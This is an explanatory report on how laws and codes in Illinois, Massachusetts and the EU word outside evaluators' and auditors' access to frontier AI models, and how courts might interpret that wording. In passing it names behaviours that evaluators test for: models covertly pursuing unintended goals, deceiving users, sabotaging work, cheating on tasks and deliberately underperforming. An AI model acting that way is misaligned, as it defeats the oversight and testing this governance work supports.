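# Should AI evaluators' access be defined by fixed rules or open standards?

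## What is evaluator access, and what separates a rule from a standard?

Evaluator access is what an AI developer lets outsiders see and do when they examine its models. The most capable models are closed, meaning that customers send them text through a website or a programming interface (API), while the company keeps the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model), training records and internal test results on its own servers. An outsider who wants to know whether such a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the company keeps its published safety promises, cannot find out much without the company's cooperation. For years companies cooperated voluntarily and on their own terms, but laws and codes of practice increasingly require them to cooperate. An access duty is an obligation, under a law or code, to give an evaluator, auditor or regulator access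 to a developer's models, records, systems or staff.

Such a duty can be written as a rule that lists what it covers, or as a standard that uses a phrase such as "appropriate access" and leaves its meaning to negotiation, official guidance or a court. The choice between them depends largely on who wants the access and what they want it for.

### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names several private evaluators. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Government evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models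 between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024, has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

Evaluators investigate different questions, such as whether a model could help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users or sabotages their work, and whether its safeguards hold when someone attacks them. They also ask how much further a criminal would get with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes the purpose more modestly, saying that outside assessments may help confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise.

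An auditor, by contrast, checks whether a developer has complied with a law or with its own safety framework, the document in which a company sets out how it will test for and limit severe risks. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised before release, and whether the people who approved the release saw the results. Querying the model can't answer these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or an organisation. It uses "audit" for a systematic examination that can include both. The narrower sense, a compliance check, is more useful when drafting a duty, because checking compliance and evaluating a model require different material.

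METR has both evaluated models and reviewed developers' risk assessments, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the two separately. To test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. It used software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Because the estimate depended so heavily on how cheating was counted, a score would have been nearly useless without a close look at what the model had done.

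METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, used quite different material, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions about particular passages. Other exercises need access to both models and internal information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information on how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR was assessing the companies and used the models as part of the evidence.

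A regulator is the public authority that enforces the duty. It may examine a developer itself or rely on what evaluators and auditors find, and unlike them, it can usually back a request with a penalty. Brundage and colleagues observe that governments seldom audit directly and matter more in setting standards and in enforcement after a violation. The differences between these roles complicate drafting, because a list of items that suits a model test would give an auditor almost nothing useful.

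### Kinds of access

The usual terms for evaluator access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave them definitions that later writers on AI have built on. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to candidate next words, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. White-box access is full access to the weights and internal computation. It lets the evaluator compute gradients, which show how a result would shift if each weight changed, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

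More access allows more kinds of tests. An evaluator who can only query the model can run a standard set of questions or try hand-written attacks. An evaluator who can see output probabilities can use them to steer an attack. White-box access lets an evaluator automate attacks by following gradients, study the mechanisms behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally display.

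White-box methods do not require the weights to leave the company. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. A duty to "provide the model weights" might therefore mean sending a file or opening a supervised terminal, which are very different demands for a company worried about theft. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination. This is compatible with the title of the Casper paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, because a necessary minimum may still not be enough.

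The version of the model the evaluator gets also matters. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals. Other models are released late or not at all. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A duty that applies only to released models would not have covered it during that time.

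Access can also include reasoning traces (also called "chain of thought"), the text that a model produces while working through a problem, before it answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these traces can help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining to do it or holding back.

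Specialists disagree about whether these items count as black-, grey- or white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning traces as black-box. Hurel and colleagues borrow their three levels but class the traces as grey-box, as do Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues place them outside the scheme. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data has been classed as white-box (Casper), grey-box (Charnock, Hurel) and outside the scheme (Brundage). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, with no view of the model's internals. A law requiring "grey-box access" would look like a technical specification, but two competent engineers could comply with it by handing over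 different things.

Much of what an auditor needs lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to source code, documentation, training data, and the findings of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues give a longer list, which includes board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, organisation charts, user complaints, signed statements from management, and permission to sit in on meetings. It also includes interviews with staff, partly to check the documents and partly because some things never get written down. "Artifact" can refer to any item an evaluator may need, from a model version to a set of logs, but the word fits interviews badly, so a duty that covers only artifacts may leave them out.

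Finally, access includes the conditions evaluators work under. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a dimension separate from access to the model and information about it, and note that under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Query limits can matter as much as time, because a developer may grant every form of black-box access but allow too few queries for statistically meaningful results. Evaluators also need enough computing power to run and repeat their tests, and a model that doesn't change during testing. Brundage and colleagues report that updates made mid-evaluation have invalidated earlier results.

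### Rules, standards and what lies between them

Suppose a town wants to control how fast people drive. A 50 km/h limit is a rule, a legal command whose content is fixed before anyone acts, so any driver with a speedometer can obey it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, a legal command whose content is settled when it is applied. A police officer, and perhaps later a judge, decides what was reasonable given the rain, the traffic and the school across the road. The limit permits 50 on black ice and forbids 55 on an empty road at dawn. A judge applying the standard can get both cases right, but the driver has to guess the judge's view in advance.

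"Provide the model weights" and "provide appropriate access" differ in the same way. A developer can comply with the first on the day it takes effect, and everyone can see if it hasn't. But that rule doesn't give an evaluator the results of the company's internal tests, and it gives one who only wants to run queries the most valuable file the company owns. "Appropriate access" can cover both evaluators' needs. But a developer could also sincerely claim that a week of API queries was appropriate, and nobody can authoritatively say otherwise until a regulator or court has applied the phrase. Legal economists have a way of weighing these advantages as costs.

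Precisely worded rules still need interpretation. In a classic example from a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of doubtful cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he used the term "open texture" to describe how legal terms leave their application to unforeseen cases undecided. He gave two reasons for it: legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and because they have not foreseen the toy car, they have not decided whether to give up some of the park's quiet for the children playing with it.

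"Model weights" has a penumbra of this kind. Many AI products surround the main model with smaller ones, such as classifiers that screen prompts and answers, or a router that decides which model handles a request. Each of these has its own weights, as does every checkpoint saved during training. Whether a duty to provide "the model weights" covers them is unclear in the same way as the toy car case. "Appropriate access" also has a core, since a developer that gives nobody access has breached it on any reading.

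Lon Fuller of Harvard replied to Hart the same year with the example of a working military truck that some patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that whoever wrote the rule meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that people cannot apply even plain words without asking what the rule is for. If he was right, an access duty that states its purpose will be easier to apply to a new component than one that only lists what it covers, however carefully.

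Rule and standard are therefore the two ends of a scale. A closed list of artifacts is near the rule end. An example list, which is a general duty followed by illustrations and usually the words "including but not limited to", is closer to the standard end. So is the wording Charnock and colleagues quote from AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations: "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". "Sufficient" is open to interpretation, but the stated purpose limits what it can mean. "Appropriate access" with no further qualification is close to the standard end.

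A drafter controls both how precise the words are and who decides what they leave open. A duty to hand over "any document the evaluator requests in writing" is precise, but it leaves the whole decision to the evaluator. The EU code, by contrast, allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues both complain that it does not define what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose treating black-box access as best practice, grey-box as the state of the art and white-box as the more innovative option, but they have no power to impose this reading. Meanwhile, developers and evaluators settle the matter between themselves, and what most regulated firms already do may come to be treated as what the code requires.

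When to settle the details is a separate choice. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, welcomed a draft under which those words would include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the provider grants to its own employees. Officials would then have settled their meaning after the Act passed but before any particular evaluation began, so the two sides would not have to argue about it during one. The item about employees is a hybrid of a rule and a standard. It is precise, because a developer can look up what access its employees have on any given day, but what it covers changes whenever the company's tools do.

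A drafter can also combine the two forms, for instance by listing a floor and adding an open phrase. A floor is a minimum that the developer must provide in every case, and it does not limit what else may be required. The drafter then has to decide separately, for each thing an evaluator or auditor may need, whether the text should fix it in advance and, if not, who should settle it and by when. These things may include weights, a helpful-only model, board minutes or four weeks of working time.

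## How do current laws and codes word the duty to give access?

Only a few legal texts so far entitle outsiders to examine the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most describe this access in an open phrase followed by a few examples. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives access to auditors, and a proposal that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026 would give it to both auditors and evaluators. In the EU, the AI Act gives access to the European Commission, which regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code covers evaluations that developers arrange themselves. A 2025 US Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to a list.

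| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | Key words | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, section 10(d) | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Auditor | "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Standard with one example |
| Massachusetts S.3228, audit clause | Passed the Senate 24 July 2026; in conference with the House | Auditor | Same as Illinois | Standard with one example |
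| Massachusetts S.3228, evaluation clause | Same | Evaluator | Same, plus the "most capable frontier models" and answers to questions | Standard with two examples and a separate duty to answer |
| EU AI Act, Article 92(3) | In force | Regulator, or experts it appoints | APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | Standard with two examples |
| EU Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 2 | In force since 10 August 2026 | Regulator, or experts it appoints | Access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", chosen from an open menu | Standard that becomes a rule in each case |
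| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3 | Final since July 2025; voluntary | Evaluator | "appropriate" access | Standard, with a number for time |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposed in 2025 | Regulator | Data, weights, architecture, and interface or implementation | Nearest to a rule |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted 2026 | Auditor | Working groups will write the standards | Undecided |

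### Illinois

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, a guide to the act by the law firm Fisher Phillips. From 2028, the act requires some companies to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with section 10, which covers their safety frameworks and public reports. This duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

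The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations", so what counts as necessary depends on what the auditor has to check. Section 10 lists ten topics that a company's framework must address, including how it secures unreleased weights, how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must also follow its framework. An auditor can't tell whether a company reviewed its assessments before a release without seeing some record of the decision, so the clause covers those records although it doesn't mention them. An auditor would find it hard to claim a copy of the weights, because checking how a company secures them rarely requires having them.

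The single example in the clause, unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the act, works like a rule. The act lets companies redact passages in these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Without the example, a company might argue that the same reasons justify keeping those passages from the auditor. The example guarantees the auditor the full text whatever else the two sides disagree about, though this is a low minimum of access.

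The clause gives the auditor no express right to interview anyone, and "materials" may not cover interviews. Yet the auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Documents can show who holds a post, but it is hard to learn from them whether that person could have stopped a release. The clause also doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, which matters if a dispute reaches court.

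The Illinois act also lets companies impose security protocols on the auditor, such as limiting note-taking, restricting the copying and removal of materials, and requiring the auditor to read them on the company's premises. The Massachusetts proposal has almost the same sentence but allows only "reasonable" security protocols, a word the Illinois act omits. An auditor in Illinois could therefore receive every document the clause covers but have to read them on site without taking notes, and so struggle to write the report.

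Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", another open phrase that affects how much access an audit needs. Accountants have long had such standards, but AI safety auditors mostly do not. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that trade groups opposed the Illinois bill for this reason, arguing that certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. The center calls the argument weak, but it is hard to know which materials an audit needs before anyone has agreed how to do the audit.

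Once the audits begin, each audit report must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. This will let outsiders compare some of what different companies showed their auditors.

The act gives evaluators much less. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its release reports must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But section 10 doesn't entitle an evaluator to access a model, see a document or have a question answered.

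Federal law could eventually replace the Illinois wording. The act requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions, including third-party audits with requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the act's own. A company that chose to follow a designated federal law would count as complying with the Illinois act, and its auditor would then presumably rely on the federal access clause.

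### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal is part of a $575.4 million economic development package. The state Senate passed it just after midnight on 24 July 2026, as Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. Senator Rush offered the access clauses in an amendment, printed on 23 July as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The bill as passed, the Massachusetts Legislature's S.3228, repeats those clauses word for word.

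The Massachusetts bill may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its own version, with no provisions on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. Six negotiators from the two chambers began trying to reconcile the versions on 30 July and were still negotiating on 3 December. If the chambers have not passed a common text by 5 January 2027, the whole bill lapses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports a split over the bill between Anthropic and other technology companies.

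The proposal has one access clause for auditors and another for evaluators. The audit clause follows Illinois closely. The evaluation clause uses the same "reasonably necessary" wording but adds "the large frontier developer's most capable frontier models" to the examples. It also lets the evaluator ask relevant questions about the models, the likelihood of catastrophic risks and the safeguards, and requires the company to give reasonable responses.

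Naming the most capable models prevents a company from offering last year's model and arguing that it was enough for the purpose. The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by whether it has been released, so the phrase appears to cover models that a company uses only internally. The wording also stays current without amendment, because a new model automatically takes the place of the old one.

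But the phrase doesn't specify how deep the access must go, and the clause doesn't mention a helpful-only version. An evaluator who wanted one would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary. They would have a decent case, since the bill requires an independent assessment of each type of catastrophic risk that takes the model's capabilities into account. The company could reply that results from its own tests of a version without refusals were sufficient. The open phrase therefore still governs almost everything about how the evaluator examines the models on the list.

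Only the evaluation clause includes a right to ask questions. This is odd, because an auditor checking how a company made its decisions probably needs to talk to staff more than an evaluator running tests does. The bill's drafters may have assumed that auditors would ask questions anyway. But if the negotiators keep the text, a company could cite the difference between the clauses to argue that the auditor's right is narrower.

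The proposed schedule makes the wording more important. The Massachusetts Legislature's text requires an independent evaluation at least once every 120 days. If each took 20 business days, which the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, evaluators would be at work for nearly a quarter of the year. Companies may also divide the work among several evaluators. Each evaluator could then presumably claim only the access its own part required, so a specialist in biological weapons might see little of the cybersecurity testing.

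The bill's penalties do not explicitly cover refusing an evaluator access. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking the company's own framework. The bill also requires the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications, but not for the access they should receive.

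### The European Union

Article 92(3) of the AI Act is worded as openly as the American clauses, but the party seeking access decides what that access covers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents it has already requested are not enough, according to the consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 92*. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It may begin by discussing internal tests and safeguards with the company. A formal request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine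 AI model providers* (2026).

The Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts. An outside evaluator therefore has no right of its own under Article 92, and can use the Commission's powers only if the Commission appoints it.

Article 92 left the practical details to a further regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplied them on 20 July and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 of the regulation requires every decision requesting access to specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" and a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle). Without these minimums, a company could provide an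 interface too slow for the evaluator to finish its tests.

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include:

- access through APIs, and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while someone is interacting with the model.

The Commission may also request every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and the regulation makes clear that it may request more. Companies must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

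A developer can't tell from the AI Act and the regulation whether it will one day have to open its weights. But once it receives a decision, it should know exactly what to provide and by when. Officials who already know what they want to find out write the decision, which is in effect a rule for one company and one evaluation. The Illinois wording, "reasonably necessary", is about as vague as "appropriate", but there the auditor and the company must work out the meaning themselves, and the company holds the documents while they do.

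#### From draft to final text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* both report that the draft already required each decision to specify the means of access and already included the list of options. Critics objected most to the last option, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

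AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, complained that this would vary from company to company and proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called the access unlimited and disproportionate in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and treat model access as a last resort. It also objected that the list seemed non-exhaustive.

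The final text limits the purpose of access, as these critics wanted, but does not shorten the list of kinds of access. Access must now be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which is fairly close to what AI & Partners proposed. The reference to employees stayed and now follows the words "may include but is not limited to". CCIA Europe had complained that the wording was ambiguous, and the Commission resolved the ambiguity in its own favour. The change also closes a possible loophole in the draft, under which a company that restricted what its staff could see might have claimed that the same restriction applied to the Commission.

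The two sides also disagreed about logs. The draft allowed the Commission to make a company "disable and remove" any logging that could record what the Commission did with the model. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the draft, supported this because a company that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe objected that companies need logs to monitor security, and that the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. It suggested controlled evaluation environments and promises of confidentiality instead. The final text keeps the power to have logging disabled, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, but drops the words "and remove". It contains no guidance on how a company should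 detect intruders while logging is disabled.

One of Uuk's seven recommendations was that the length of an evaluation should match the complexity and risk of the model, and that the Commission should be able to extend it. Article 2 doesn't provide for this. It sets a deadline for granting access, but the regulation sets no minimum for how long the access must last. The Commission could presumably set a duration among the "conditions" in a particular decision, but evaluators can't count on it.

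The other was that the regulation should expressly cover versions of the model without safety mitigations, as well as the version with them. The final menu does not name versions without mitigations. It could still cover them, because it is open-ended and companies must give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. But a company may not already have such a version, and a duty to give access to a model does not clearly require the company to make one.

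Uuk had more success on the independence of the experts who would use the access. The final text requires them to declare their interests, which the draft did not, and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. It leaves out the 12-month ban on joining an AI company afterwards that Uuk wanted, and does not require the Commission to publish the declarations. Uuk also recommended letting the Commission order urgent interim measures after it has opened proceedings as well as before, but the final article still covers only the period before.

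### The EU code of practice

The Commission's powers apply when it decides to investigate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, covers evaluations that developers organise themselves. The Commission received the final version in July 2025. PPC Land lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that committed to it, while Meta declined. Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter deals with evaluations and sets "appropriate" as the standard for access.

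Charnock and colleagues propose matching the code's three meanings of "appropriate" to black-, grey- and white-box access, which would make the code more definite. Their black-box level, which would count as best practice, is fairly generous because it includes raw reasoning traces and a helpful-only model. At the grey-box level, an evaluator could also fine-tune the model to test whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability. At the white-box level, the evaluator could look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

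The code offers its three meanings as alternatives, so a developer could choose the least demanding one and still comply. The proposal would therefore mainly set a minimum. Evaluators would have a firm claim to a helpful-only model and raw reasoning traces, but they would have to negotiate for any deeper access.

This works only if the code adopts the definitions along with the labels. Specialists disagree about which access level reasoning traces belong to, so a code that only equated best practice with "black-box access" could let a developer withhold them. A better code would list the items at each level and omit labels such as "black-box".

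The code mostly uses open standards, but it sets a fixed period of 20 business days for access. An evaluator can cite that figure if a developer offers only one week. A rule about time is also easier to write than one about models or documents, because a business day will mean the same thing after the technology has changed.

### Lists and unfinished standards

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is the proposal that comes closest to fixing in advance what developers must disclose. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to give information about it to a new evaluation program in the US Department of Energy. The information would include data, weights, architecture, and the interface or implementation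 of the system.

Under this bill, a developer could not argue that the weights were unnecessary for a particular test. But the list is not exhaustive. According to MIRI, the items illustrate a broader duty to provide the "detailed information required to carry out the evaluation program". If officials wanted something else, such as the results of the company's own tests, the dispute would be over what the program required, much as in Illinois it would be over what was "reasonably necessary".

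The items would suit a government department that wanted to run and study the model itself, but they would be of little use to an auditor.

Other states have dropped the question or put it off. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the provision was removed during months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend legislation on licensing independent auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a bill in early 2027.

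California's laws do more to set up the AI auditing profession than to define what auditors may see. According to the Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties, which will set standards and procedures for the organisations that verify AI companies' compliance. If anyone defines what those organisations can ask for, it will most likely be these working groups. They could write a list, an open phrase or a mixture, and could revise it without a new law.

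## How would a dispute over these phrases be decided?

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public version refuses most of the test questions, so the evaluator asks for the helpful-only version, which has no trained refusals. The developer offers only the interface that its customers use. No court has yet interpreted any of these access clauses, but their wording and how judges usually decide similar cases give a fair idea of how each side would argue.

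In Illinois the evaluator's request would fail immediately, because only an auditor has a right of access there. The Illinois wording would matter only if an auditor made the same request, perhaps to check what the company has said about the model's dangers. In Massachusetts the evaluator could rely on the evaluation clause if the bill becomes law. In the EU the European Commission would have to make the request, perhaps after appointing the evaluator as one of its experts.

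### Does "materials" include a model?

The Illinois auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the clause gives one example, the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer's lawyers would probably first argue that a model does not count as "materials". They could support this with a canon, one of the presumptions American judges use when a law's wording is unclear.

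Under the canon *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), judges read a general word in light of the specific words listed with it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain ordered undersized grouper thrown overboard after an officer found them on his boat. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A fish is a tangible object in ordinary English, but the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law did not cover it. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned, partly from this canon, that a "tangible object" listed after records and documents must be something used to record or preserve information. The dissenters replied that Congress used the word "any" to cover tangible objects of every kind.

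By the same reasoning, "materials" in Illinois would mean documents about safety and would exclude a working model, as the fish was excluded in *Yates*. But the general words in *Yates* came at the end of a list, while in Illinois they come before a single example. Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, in their handbook *Reading Law* (2012), limit the canon to general words that follow at least two specific ones. With only one item, it is hard to tell what kind of thing a list covers.

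Under a second canon, *expressio unius*, a list excludes whatever it leaves out. If a café posts a sign allowing guide dogs, other dogs are presumably not allowed. The canon applies only when the list looks complete. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), a disability law provided that employers' job requirements "may include" a rule against endangering other people. A refinery worker argued that this ruled out a requirement about endangering oneself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because "may include" suggested an open list. The phrase in Illinois and Massachusetts, "including, but not limited to", is more explicit, so a developer would get little help from *expressio unius*.

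Judges disagree about how the phrase affects *ejusdem generis*. One federal appeals court held in *Cooper Distributing v. Amana Refrigeration* (1995) that "including, but not limited to" rules out the canon. Another, in Chicago, read the phrase more narrowly in *Shelby County State Bank v. Van Diest Supply* (2002). In that case, a supplier claimed rights over all of a farm business's inventory, "including but not limited to" goods it had sold the business. The court limited the claim to those goods because it would be odd to claim everything and then describe only a small part of it. Both cases concerned contracts, and neither would bind an Illinois state court interpreting a statute.

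The rest of the Illinois act contains evidence for both readings. The act defines "model weight" and uses the term in its provisions on cybersecurity and incidents, but not in the access clause. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party to evaluate, so the drafters knew that outsiders sometimes receive models, and they described this in different words from those in the access clause. An exemption from public-records law lists "materials" beside work papers and notes, which also suggests that the word refers to documents.

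On the other side, the act uses "documents" elsewhere, so the choice of "materials" here suggests something broader, as does the word "all". The developer seems to have a slightly stronger case for withholding a running model, but would find it much harder to withhold the results of its own tests on a helpful-only version, since those are documents on any reading.

#### What the Massachusetts example changes

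The evaluation clause in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228* lists the company's "most capable frontier models" among the materials, so for evaluators, a model must be a kind of material.

Auditors could use the same example to argue that "materials" also covers models in the bill's audit clause, a few paragraphs earlier, because judges usually presume that a word keeps its meaning within a section. But judges also presume that when lawmakers put words in one clause and omit them from its neighbour, they did so on purpose. The two presumptions are compatible if "materials" can include models in both clauses but only the evaluator has a guaranteed right to them. An auditor would then have to show that the audit required a model.

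The Massachusetts wording could affect an Illinois case, though it would carry little weight. An auditor could cite it as evidence that lawmakers use "materials" to cover models. The developer could answer that Massachusetts had to add models by name.

### What does the assigned task require?

Even if "materials" includes models, the auditor or evaluator must show that the model is "reasonably necessary". American judges have long read "necessary" loosely. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power to pass "necessary and proper" laws covers useful measures as well as indispensable ones. "Reasonably" loosens the word further. A developer could not win merely by showing that someone could write some kind of report without the model. A judge would more likely ask whether something less intrusive than the requested access would do the work the law assigns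 about as well.

In Illinois, the assigned work is to audit compliance with section 10 of the act. Most of that section concerns the company's safety framework and reports, which an auditor can check from records. But section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that nobody can tell whether "our model cannot help build a weapon" is false without testing a version that doesn't refuse. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, gives this argument some support. It expects AI auditors to substantiate judgments about model safety and verify whether safeguards work.

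The developer can fairly reply that test results, logs and internal messages would be better evidence than a new experiment. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor needs to know what evidence the developer had when it made the claim. If the developer promised in its framework to run tests on a helpful-only model, the auditor could demand proof that it ran them. In Illinois, the auditor would probably get access to the records of those tests, but not to the model.

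The Massachusetts evaluator, by contrast, assesses both the model's capabilities and the developer's safeguards. It needs the public version to see whether the safeguards hold, and a helpful-only version to see what the model could do if they failed. The developer's test results would be a poor substitute, because an assessment that relies on them is hardly independent.

The evaluator could also argue that the helpful-only version is one of the "most capable frontier models". It generally meets the bill's definition of a frontier model, and it will complete dangerous tasks that the public version refuses. The developer would answer that the public version is able to do those tasks but refuses, so the two versions are equally capable and the evaluator already has access to one of them.

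That answer has a weakness, because judges avoid readings that make words redundant. If the public interface were enough, the clause would give the evaluator of a released model only what any customer can buy. The clause would still have some effect for unreleased models, so the argument isn't conclusive, but the evaluator in the example has a better case than the Illinois auditor.

The bill also requires evaluators to assess how far a model can automate AI research. Models seldom refuse ordinary programming work, so an evaluator hired only for that assessment would find it harder to explain why the public version was inadequate.

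#### The EU test

In the EU, what access is "appropriate" depends on the objectives the Commission states in its request. A broad objective, such as measuring what the model could contribute to a biological attack, makes access to a helpful-only version easy to justify. If the Commission only wanted to know whether the public safeguards worked, the developer could fairly object that the test should use the public version.

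EU judges also apply a general principle of proportionality, which the Court of Justice set out in *Fedesa* (1990). A measure must be suitable for its aim, be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and impose no burden out of proportion to the aim. The European Commission gives proportionality as one reason for requiring each decision to specify the means of access.

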